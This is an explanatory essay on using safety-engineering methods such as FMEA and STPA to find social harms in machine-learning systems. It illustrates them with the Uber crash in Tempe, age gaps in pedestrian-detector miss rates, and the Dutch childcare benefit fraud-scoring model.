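# Bias, weak human oversight and other social risks in the safety engineering of machine-learning systems

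## What safety engineering does and what counts as a social harm

Safety engineering is the discipline of identifying how a system could cause harm and designing controls against it, during development and in use. It took shape around the Second World War, when military operators noticed that many accidents came from avoidable flaws in technology and from human factors (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). Engineers in aerospace, nuclear power and medical devices have since relied on it, mostly against physical accidents such as crashes, explosions and leaks.

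Machine-learning systems can cause physical accidents, but they also harm people in other ways. Instead of writing out the rules by which a program decides, developers fit a model to past data, and the model then produces a score, label or prediction for each new case. Such a model may wrongly flag people from one group as fraudsters far more often than people from another, and the official responsible for catching the mistakes may lack both the time and the information to do so. Specialists disagree about whether this is a safety failure that engineers should look for in advance, as they look for faults in brakes and valves, largely because they disagree about how far the word "safety" should reach. The basic terms of safety engineering, however, cover more than the field's history of crashes and explosions would suggest.

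### Loss, hazard, control and risk

In safety engineering, a loss is an outcome people want to avoid, such as a gas cooker causing a fire or explosion that injures someone. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as unburnt gas collecting in the kitchen. A hazard does not always lead to a loss. If a window is open and nobody strikes a match, the gas disperses. A control is anything that keeps the system out of the hazard, such as a valve that closes when the flame goes out, a rule against leaving pans unattended, or a person who checks the knobs before going to bed. Risk combines how likely a loss is with how severe it would be.

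In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define these terms more strictly. Losses include death, property damage, pollution, a damaged reputation, a leak of sensitive information and "any other loss that is unacceptable to the stakeholders". A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. They distinguish hazards from losses because engineers control only the hazards. The designers of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material, which is a hazard, but they cannot control whether the wind carries it to a town. A hazard must also describe the whole system, so "brake failure" does not qualify. It is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who starts with causes will miss others.

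A wrongly refused benefit counts as a loss under this definition once someone with a stake in the system names it as one. Leveson and Thomas write that management, government regulations or customers may define the losses, but a person whom a model scores may have no say in any of these. Other parts of the profession use a narrower list. A presentation on the US military's system safety standard, from the conference archive of the defence industry association NDIA, lists death or injury, environmental impact and money under severity. An unfair refusal would register on such a scale only through its financial cost. A loss has to mean an outcome that the people affected by a system find unacceptable if the same analysis is to cover both a crash and a refusal.

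### Why reliable parts do not make a safe system

The sociologist Charles Perrow began to doubt that a system is safe if all its parts work after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced correct but misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted.

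Perrow's theory of accidents rests on two properties of systems. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned for. It is tightly coupled when trouble in one part spreads quickly and there is little slack for a delay or a substitute. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one. Perrow holds that accidents in systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants, are rare but inevitable, and in that sense normal. His chart of industries places welfare agencies near universities, as complex and loosely coupled. An agency that lets a model's score stop a payment overnight loses some of the slack that made it loosely coupled.

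Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, but not his pessimism. They object that he considers only one remedy, redundancy (spare parts and duplicate checks), which does add complexity. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen the coupling. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the airspace into sectors with few links between them. They also point out that many accidents happen without the component failures that begin Perrow's accidents.

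The crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw in September 1993 is one of these. The software held back the braking systems until it registered signs of a landing, including 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft touched down in a crosswind, one side first, and its wheels skimmed over water on the runway. Nine seconds passed before the thrust reversers deployed, and two people died. Thomas (2018) stresses in lecture slides that the software operated exactly as designed. The designers had used weight and wheel speed to detect whether the aircraft was on the ground, but in unusual weather it could be on the ground without meeting those thresholds. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to two tons. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in a similar way. The probe's legs produced false signals as they unfolded, the software registered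 a touchdown, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface.

Dulac and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is a property of the whole system, so examining one valve cannot show whether a plant is safe. The two qualities can conflict. An operator who prevents an accident by breaking a bad procedure is unreliable but safe. The crew at Three Mile Island acted reliably by following their training, but made the accident worse.

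A model can likewise run without interruption, meet its accuracy target in every test and still lead an office to refuse the wrong people. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* that developers who measure only accuracy, robustness or a simple fairness score are assessing one component of a larger system. In their view, social harms emerge from interactions among the model, its users and its surroundings, so analysts have to look for harms in those interactions.

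### FMEA: starting from the parts

Components still need examining, and Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, or FMEA, is a common way to do it. The US military developed it in the 1940s, according to ASQ's *FMEA*, a guide from an American professional society for quality management. Rismani and colleagues divide it into seven steps, which the cooker's safety valve can illustrate (the scores are invented):

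1. List the functions of the part, or the steps of the process. The valve should close when the flame goes out.
2. Identify each failure mode, meaning a way in which a function can go wrong. The valve sticks open.
3. Describe the effect and score its severity from 1 to 10. Gas fills the kitchen, which could kill: 10.
4. Find the cause and score how often it is likely to occur, from 1 to 10. Grease clogs the spring: 3.
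5. Identify the controls that would reveal the failure and score detection from 1 to 10. Most people would smell the gas: 4.
6. Multiply the scores into a risk priority number: severity × occurrence × detection = 10 × 3 × 4 = 120.
7. Recommend actions, beginning with the failure modes that have the highest numbers.

The risk priority number runs from 1 to 1,000. By the usual convention, a higher detection score means that a failure is harder to detect. On the scales in Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, 1 means that existing controls are almost certain to detect the failure and 10 means that no known control would. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale in reverse, with 10 for the failures most likely to be detected. Taken literally, their wording would give easily detected failures a higher priority, so multiplying the scores makes sense only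 with the usual convention.

Even then, failures of very different seriousness can get the same number. An article in the trade magazine Quality Digest (2020) compares two failure modes that both score 240. The first has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 8 and a detection score of 3, so inspectors catch nearly all the faulty items, but any they miss can kill the customer. The second scores 3, 8 and 10, and can cause minor annoyance at worst. Older practice therefore required attention to any severity of 9 or 10, whatever the overall number. The handbook that the American and German car industry bodies published in 2019 replaces the number with a table of "action priorities" that gives most weight to severity. The American body, AIAG, also notes this change on its page *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*.

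Discrimination fits awkwardly into these scales. The lower severity ranks in the Mississippi State document depend on how annoyed the customer is, and a person whom a model turns down may not be a customer at all. Discrimination is also hard to detect, because no single wrong refusal looks like discrimination. Without a comparison between groups, an accurate detection score would often be close to 10. More basically, a model that predicts exactly what its developers asked for has not failed in the reliability engineer's sense, even if the outcome is unfair. An FMEA team can still catch the problem, but only if someone has listed equal treatment as one of the system's functions.

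### STPA: starting from the losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works in the opposite direction. It is based on Leveson's theory of accidents and now has a cross-industry standard, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). The method has four steps.

Analysts first define the purpose of the analysis. They list the losses, derive the hazards that could lead to them, and restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. If the hazard is that two aircraft come too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance.

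They then draw the control structure, a map of who controls what. Each controller, whether a person, an organisation or a piece of software, sends control actions downwards and receives feedback from below. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls; a person's process model is what they believe about that thing. Including a control action on the map does not imply that it will be obeyed. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the map is sometimes enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller who lacks the feedback to choose a safe action, or feedback that goes to someone who cannot act on it.

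The third step is to search for unsafe control actions, which are instructions or decisions that create a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this happens. The aircraft examples below are theirs, and the benefits office example is hypothetical.

| How the action is unsafe | Automatic brakes on an aircraft | An office that pays benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | No braking after landing | No payment to a person who qualifies |
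| Somebody gives it when it does harm | Braking during take-off | A repayment demand to a person who owes nothing |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking begins too long after touchdown | Payments stop before anyone has looked into the suspicion |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | A freeze on payments continues after the claimant has cleared up the doubt |

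Leveson and Thomas treat an action in the wrong amount, such as weak braking on landing or an excessive deduction from a benefit, as a form of the harmful action in the second row. Jatho and colleagues, who adapted the scheme for machine learning, replace the duration category with one for wrong amounts.

In the fourth step, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might occur and why a safe action might not reach the process as intended. For example, a sensor might give a false reading, or an official might believe that a score has been checked when it has not. The analysts turn their findings into design requirements.

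Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the others found and many more, at lower cost. This claim needs some caution because they are describing their own method and refer readers to workshop presentations for the evidence. They also acknowledge that STPA is a worst-case analysis and produces no probabilities. A team can rank its findings by the seriousness of the losses, but needs other sources to learn how often each is likely to happen. Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, assign FMEA to scenarios that are unreliable but not unsafe and STPA to those that are unsafe but not unreliable, with an overlap where something both breaks and endangers people. A model that discriminates while working as specified would fall under STPA.

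### Kinds of social harm and where bias enters

A social harm is harm to people or groups through how they are treated, described or served. A social risk is the possibility of such a harm, which analysts judge by its likelihood and severity. One common kind of harm is unequal allocation, in which a system helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit, and members of some groups lose out without good reason. Another is demeaning representation, as when an image generator produces insulting caricatures of a minority, which counts as harm even if nobody loses money or an opportunity. A third is poor service for some people, such as a telephone system that cannot understand a regional accent. These harms can overlap. If the telephone system is the only way to claim a benefit, a caller with that accent may also lose the benefit.

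Bias is an unjustified systematic difference in how a system treats or serves groups of people. If an eye disease is more common among old people, for example, a good screening tool will flag a larger share of them than of young people. This difference is justified because it reflects the groups' base rates, meaning the share of each group that has the disease.

Bias can enter through the choice of what to predict, before developers collect any data. Developers can rarely measure what users care about, so they train the model on a measurable substitute, called a proxy target. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients might train a model on past spending. Patients who had trouble getting care will have low spending, so the model will rank them as healthy. Weight on the wheels was a similar proxy for being on the ground at Warsaw, but it failed in particular weather, while spending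 fails for particular people. Jatho and colleagues found a similar gap between the stated goal and the target of American risk scores for prescription drugs.

The data can also introduce bias. Some groups supply few examples, and official records often reflect where officials looked. If inspectors visited one district more than others, they will have found more fraud there. Fitting the model can add bias too, because developers usually adjust a model to reduce its average error, and mistakes about a small group barely change the average. Deleting the column that records ethnicity or sex does not help much, because a postcode or job history may carry nearly the same information. Finally, people can introduce bias when they use the model. They may set a threshold for action that harms one group most, apply the model to a population unlike the one in the training data, or overrule its output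 for some applicants and follow it for others.

### Testing group by group

A single accuracy figure hides differences between groups, so the same error rate should be calculated separately for each one. Suppose that 9,000 honest people claim a benefit, 8,100 from a majority group and 900 from a minority. A fraud-detection model wrongly flags 585 of them, or 6.5 per cent, which a manager might find tolerable. But it flags 405 people from the majority, or 5 per cent, and 180 from the minority, or 20 per cent. An honest member of the minority is therefore four times as likely to be flagged, and the overall rate stays low only because the minority is small.

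Which error to compare between groups depends on the harm it causes. A fraud model harms honest claimants through false alarms, but in cancer screening a missed case usually does more damage. A screening model can have the same false alarm rate in every group and still miss more cancers in one of them, which a test that compared only false alarms would not detect.

Testers also face practical obstacles. They need to know who belongs to which group, and many organisations do not hold that information. Figures for small groups are unstable. If a test includes only 40 honest people from some group and the true rate of false alarms is 5 per cent, the expected number of false alarms is two, but chance alone will produce four or more about one time in seven. Testers also have to think of the right groups, since a model may serve women well on average and older women badly. When they find a difference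 in rates, somebody still has to find out what caused it and judge whether anything justifies it.

### Human oversight as one control among others

Human oversight means having people watch, question, override or stop a system. Safety engineers treat it as a control, and not a strong one. *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from NIOSH, the American institute for workplace safety, recommends eliminating the hazard first, then substituting something less dangerous, adding engineering controls, relying on administrative controls and, last, handing out protective equipment. The guidance does not mention oversight of a model, but such oversight most resembles an administrative control because it depends on people following a procedure. The US military standard, in a passage reproduced by the defence procurement reference site AcqNotes, advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training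 and protective equipment for hazards with catastrophic or critical consequences. According to Quality Digest, inspection by a person cannot score better than 6 for detection under the car industry's 2019 handbook.

Quality Digest illustrates the reasoning with a factory case from the Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo. Workers had to seat a metal flange correctly in a holder before a press drilled four holes in it, and the factory relied on their vigilance. The factory then ran electric wires to the three contact points so that the drill would not start unless the flange touched all of them. The wiring cost about $25 in 1980s money, and mounting errors disappeared.

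Few social harms have such a simple fix, and people can notice things that no designer foresaw, but only if they have enough information, time, skill and authority. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, a flight crew that must switch off a faulty brake controller needs some sign that it is faulty. Dulac and colleagues point out that air traffic controllers have time to correct their own mistakes because the rules keep aircraft well apart. Overseers' skills must cover unusual cases, which the training at Three Mile Island left out. On an American aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority to abort a landing. A junior caseworker who must justify every departure from a score, but never has to justify following it, has much less power, regardless of the job description.

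An overseer who has all four may still go along with a wrong output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence. The person has that evidence but gives it too little weight. This weakens the case for treating a human reviewer as a second, independent check. Duplicate checks protect a system only if they do not fail for the same reason. Dulac and colleagues mention a three-engined airliner that lost oil pressure in all its engines at once because the mechanics had left the same seals off each of them. A reviewer who reads the score first, and then the records the model used to calculate it, may repeat the model's mistake.

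Bias poses a further problem for people who review cases one at a time. An official with the full file, enough time and the power to overrule the model may correct every false alarm without learning that the model wrongly flags one group four times as often as another. The disparity shows only in each group's false-alarm rate, so someone has to calculate these rates while the system is in use and send them to a person who can change the model or switch it off. In an STPA diagram, this means another feedback loop above the official.

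## Weak supervision and unequal detection in automated driving

Safety engineering plainly applies to automated driving, since a car that hits a pedestrian has indisputably caused a loss and the car industry has its own FMEA handbook. Automated driving therefore shows what weak human oversight and unequal treatment look like in such a field. The evidence on oversight comes mainly from one death that federal investigators examined in detail, and the evidence on unequal treatment comes from tests of research software on street photographs.

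### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph. She died at the scene. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using the car to test an automated driving system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

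The system combined radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph, but it never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | – | – | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg |
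| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and along the next lane by turns | No change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
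| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Too late to steer around her; software holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The label changes did so much damage because of how Uber's software predicted paths. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, which would have shown her moving steadily across the road. It then treated her as a new object and used the default prediction for the new label. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Uber's designers had set no default goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks. The software could use such a person's movements to predict that they would cross, but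 only if it had consistently labelled them as a pedestrian.

Meanwhile, Uber's trainers were using motorised dummies on a closed course to teach operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks. Operators told the investigators that they routinely encountered such people, and the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In STPA terms, the software's process model left out something the organisation knew. The system logged no sensor or software failure during the trip, so a search for broken parts would have found nothing, as at Warsaw.

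The car could still have braked. Uber had added the one-second delay because a false alarm might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second the software checked the danger and the operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her when the second began. Afterwards the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of the acceleration of gravity, but only if this would prevent the collision. If it would not, the software was designed to give an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Police tests found that the car could decelerate on that road at 92 per cent of the acceleration of gravity, or about 20 mph every second.

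Volvo had also fitted the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could react to pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Volvo's emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so its results are optimistic. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

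### Why the operator was not watching

These design decisions left the operator to handle the emergency. Uber expected her to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to intervene when a collision was imminent. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet on which operators recorded events, but its log shows no interaction at that time.

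An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. When police recreated the scene at night, the officer driving the car could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

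The board also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, or poor monitoring by someone who has come to rely on a machine. A complacent supervisor does not even look for contrary evidence, unlike a reviewer of hiring or lending advice who shows automation bias. Research that the NTSB cites found complacency in simulated industrial control rooms, air traffic control and aviation, and found that people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when those failures are rare. Making an automated car more reliable may therefore make its supervisor more likely to miss a failure.

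This problem is smaller in ordinary driving, because a driver who looks away for long drifts out of the lane and gets a fright. The supervisor of an automated car can usually look away without consequence, and usually has nothing to do when watching the road. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. From such experience, a supervisor learns that watching is unnecessary, which is true on nearly every trip.

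This explanation fits an operator whose attention drifts better than one who brings a television show to watch at work. The operator put the phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive, so her distraction was not simply a matter of attention fading during the shift. Complacency can explain that choice only as a habit from earlier trips, and the NTSB had no direct evidence of what she was thinking. She was not the only operator to break Uber's rule against phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators doing so, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. Supervisors seldom looked at recordings from the cameras facing the operators, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Finding that many violations with so little checking suggests that there was a problem with the job as well as with the operators.

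Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then introduced the tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both tasks to one person. This allowed the company to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' automated driving company, used two people. At Uber, the second person had provided an extra pair of eyes, made it harder for the first to watch television at the wheel and, in the NTSB's view, reminded the first of what the job required.

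Uber's one-second delay, its decision to switch off Volvo's system and its removal of the second operator all relied on the remaining operator, whom hardly anyone was checking. Each decision might look tolerable by itself, because engineers could defend the first two by saying that an operator was there to brake, and a manager could defend the third by saying that one operator remained. An analyst with a map of the whole control structure would have had a good chance of noticing that all three relied on the same person. Uber's group had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also covered that role. The NTSB traced the poor risk assessment and the weak supervision of operators to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that determine how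 an organisation manages safety.

Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It lowered the top speed from 45 to 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

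### Who took the blame

Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this way of distributing blame after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system, according to the definition reproduced by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a column first published in the Observer, gives the Uber operator and the operators at Three Mile Island as examples.

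The comparison is only partly convincing. Unlike the crew at Three Mile Island, the Uber operator was breaking a rule she knew, had a clear view of the road and could have taken control by touching the brake. She bears some responsibility. But she had not chosen to disable Volvo's automatic emergency braking or to work alone, and the system's only alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react. Elish's idea holds for those decisions by Uber, for which nobody faced a criminal charge.

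Blame and prevention are separate questions. The law does not allow the NTSB to assign liability, and it addressed its six recommendations to Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and an association of state vehicle authorities, with none to operators. Asking operators to concentrate harder would have been a weak, administrative control. The board wanted developers to explain, before testing on public roads, how they would deal with inattentive operators. Federal guidance at the time only encouraged companies to consider monitoring operators.

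Rules for ordinary cars have since gone further. The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires every new car from July 2026 to have a system that warns a distracted driver. Technical rules that followed in 2023 require the warning after the driver has looked away for about 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h. In Tempe, that warning would have come about 2.5 seconds before the impact. By the NTSB's estimate, the operator would then have had only about half a second to start braking in order to stop in time, although braking later would still have reduced the car's speed. Warnings earlier in the trip might have helped more. She would have received one when she looked away for 26.5 seconds, and if a supervisor had also received a report, as in Uber's later system, somebody could have called her.

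### Whom pedestrian detectors miss

Uber's sensors detected Herzberg in good time, and the failure began when the software misclassified her. A pedestrian detector, which marks the people in a camera image, can also miss a person entirely. If it misses some groups more often than others, the same car puts those groups at greater risk.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight detectors commonly used in research on 8,311 street photographs from four collections. Four detectors recognise many kinds of object and four specialise in pedestrians. Two people independently labelled the pedestrians' sex and age group, and a third settled disagreements. They produced 16,070 labels for sex and 20,115 for age, and one of the collections already included 3,513 labels for skin tone. The miss rate is the share of labelled pedestrians whom the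 detector fails to mark with a box that sufficiently overlaps their true outline box.

The table gives the miss rates from the revised version of the study, in per cent.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6 | 42.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4 | 44.3 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 26.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1 | 26.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
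| ALFNet | 36.6 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| CSP | 37.7 | 50.4 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| MGAN | 33.6 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| Average | 23.8 | 43.9 | 30.2 | 29.7 |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, by 20 percentage points on average. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and photo collection. Overall, the detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate, 20.3 and 21.5 per cent respectively.

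The result for skin tone changed completely between versions. The first version, from August 2023, reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 7.5 points on average and by nearly 10 at night. This seemed to confirm an earlier Georgia Tech study, which found detection about 5 per cent less accurate for people with darker skin, according to Futurism's *Pedestrian Problem*. King's College London publicised the finding in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents recorded it as a credible risk of harm in the entry *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023).

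Li and colleagues later changed the title to *Bias behind the Wheel* and presented the work at a software engineering conference in June 2025. In the revised results, the detectors miss lighter-skinned people slightly more often, by an average of 0.4 points. Both versions use 3,513 skin-tone labels, so a larger sample cannot explain the reversal. But the direction of the gap varied by type of detector. All four general detectors did worse on lighter skin, and three of the four specialised ones did worse on darker skin. The study no longer supports a general claim that detectors endanger darker-skinned people more, although it does not show that any particular detector is unbiased. The age gap hardly changed, from 19.7 points in the first version to 20.1 in the revised one, which is a good reason to trust it more than the skin-tone gap.

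Both results come from research models working on single photographs, while an automated car follows objects over many images and usually has other sensors. Faster R-CNN's 26 per cent miss rate for children therefore does not mean that a car using it would miss a quarter of the children on its route. On the other hand, Li and colleagues labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, so a child stepping out from behind a parked van would be harder to detect than anyone labelled in the test.

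### How the average hides the children

Children make up only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label, or 2.9 per cent. Faster R-CNN missed about 1,023 of the 19,524 adults and 154 of the children:

(1,023 + 154) ÷ 20,115 = 5.9 per cent

A manufacturer that required an overall miss rate below 6 per cent would accept this detector, although it missed children five times as often as adults. The overall rate depends little on how well the detector finds children. It would have been 5.1 per cent if the detector had found every child and 8.0 per cent if it had missed every child. A developer could improve the average as much by getting the detector to find 154 more adults as by getting it to find all the children it had missed, and the adults might well be easier to detect.

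Greater accuracy does not automatically close the gap. Li and colleagues found that the detectors were both more accurate and more equal by day than at night, which gives them some hope that accuracy and fairness can improve together. But the general detectors, which missed far fewer people than the specialised ones, had larger gaps between children and adults, at 21 to 30 points against 13 to 17. A buyer who chose the most accurate models would make children safer but increase their disadvantage relative to adults.

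The detectors' average miss rate rose from 19 per cent by day to 38 per cent at night for adults, and from 41 to 63 per cent for children. Detectors missed women as often as men by day, but at night they missed 36.6 per cent of women and 33.2 per cent of men. The percentages for children imply that only about 71 children appeared in the night photographs. That sample is large enough to show that detectors missed children more often than adults at night, but too small to establish that the gap widened after dark, since the measured increase was only three points. A safety team would need many more night photographs of children before relying on the exact figures.

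### Whether a child's size excuses the gap

Detectors have trouble with small objects, and Li and colleagues found that the bounding boxes around children tended to be smaller than those around adults. The boxes around missed pedestrians also tended to be small. One could conclude that the detectors are not biased against children, because they would treat an equally small adult the same way.

The explanation is plausible, though comparing children with adults whose boxes are the same size would test it more directly. Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison with only 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of the adults, and the gap remained, which rules out the ratio of adults to children in the test as the cause. The detectors may still have seen too few children in training, because removing adults from the test does not change a trained model.

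Children are still in greater danger when their size makes them harder to detect. Suppose a detector first picks up an adult 1.75 metres tall at a distance of 60 metres. A child of 1.10 metres appears equally tall in the image only at about 38 metres, which gives a car travelling at 30 mph 2.8 seconds of warning instead of 4.5. An adult who looks as small as that child is further away, so the car has more time to detect the adult in a later image. The child's height therefore leaves the car less time to brake, and children are also less able than most adults to judge traffic.

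For the safety engineer, the hazard is a car that keeps moving towards a person it has not detected, whether the cause is height, darkness or a shortage of training photographs. Explaining the detection gap between children and adults does not justify it. The gap still counts as bias because children need a car to brake for them as much as adults do.

The right control depends on the cause. If children are hard to detect because they occupy few pixels, a higher-resolution camera, a sensor that does not depend on apparent size, or a lower speed near schools may help. If the training data contained too few children, the developers need more photographs of children. Li and colleagues also suggest adjusting the brightness and contrast of images, which might help in the dark but cannot increase the number of pixels a child occupies.

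A human supervisor who waits for the car to raise an alarm is a poor substitute for any of these controls. The car can only raise an alarm about a pedestrian it has detected, so alarms will be missing most often for the people the detector misses most often. Monitoring the supervisor's gaze avoids this dependence, because a chime sounds when the supervisor looks away, whether or not the car has detected a pedestrian.

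## Fraud scoring in Dutch welfare

A wrongful accusation of fraud is harder to recognize as a loss than the death in Tempe, because the agency that makes it may count it as a success. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model for years without checking whether it discriminated. The city of Amsterdam checked its model before launch, found bias, tried to remove it and gave up.

### What the tax authority's model scored

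Dutch parents who work or study can claim a benefit that covers between a third and 96 per cent of their childcare costs, depending on their income. The benefits office, which was then part of the tax authority, pays it in advance based on estimates, then calculates the final amount and reclaims any excess. After a gang registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names, the office focused even more on fraud.

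From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax administration's benefits office ran a "risk classification model" every month before paying childcare and housing benefits. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the model in the most detail. The office trained the model on past applications that it had classed as correct or incorrect. The model compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare centre, and gave it a score from 0 to 1. In principle, officials checked every application that scored above 0.8, and then the next highest.

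"Incorrect" was a poor proxy target for fraud because it covered a forgotten document as well as a forged one. The model looked accurate when judged by that target. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a government study of what happened to the people selected, found that officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the cases the model selected. But the researchers also examined 2,400 files, half from the model and half from other checks, and found that officials had passed only six to fraud teams.

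### How nationality entered the score

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The office's director told the data protection authority that lacking Dutch nationality raised the risk score, but never by enough to get an application selected without other indicators. The model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, including dual nationals.

The office had a legitimate reason to check nationality when it calculated entitlement, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so a Polish nurse entitled to the benefit would score as a higher risk than a Dutch colleague with an otherwise identical application. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, since the office could have used less intrusive data and could not show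 that it needed the indicator. The office had already removed the indicator in October 2018, but only because it no longer improved the predictions.

A second indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was also linked to nationality. According to the office's own documents, its purpose was to find out how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The junior finance minister pointed it out to parliament in a letter about the roughly 79,000 people whom officials had checked after the model selected them (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among them. The selected childcare applicants had an average family income of about €21,000, compared with €70,000 for all recipients.

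Overrepresentation alone does not prove bias. Testing for bias would require comparing the groups' rates of false alarms, but the government has said that it can no longer reconstruct whether the model selected people correctly.

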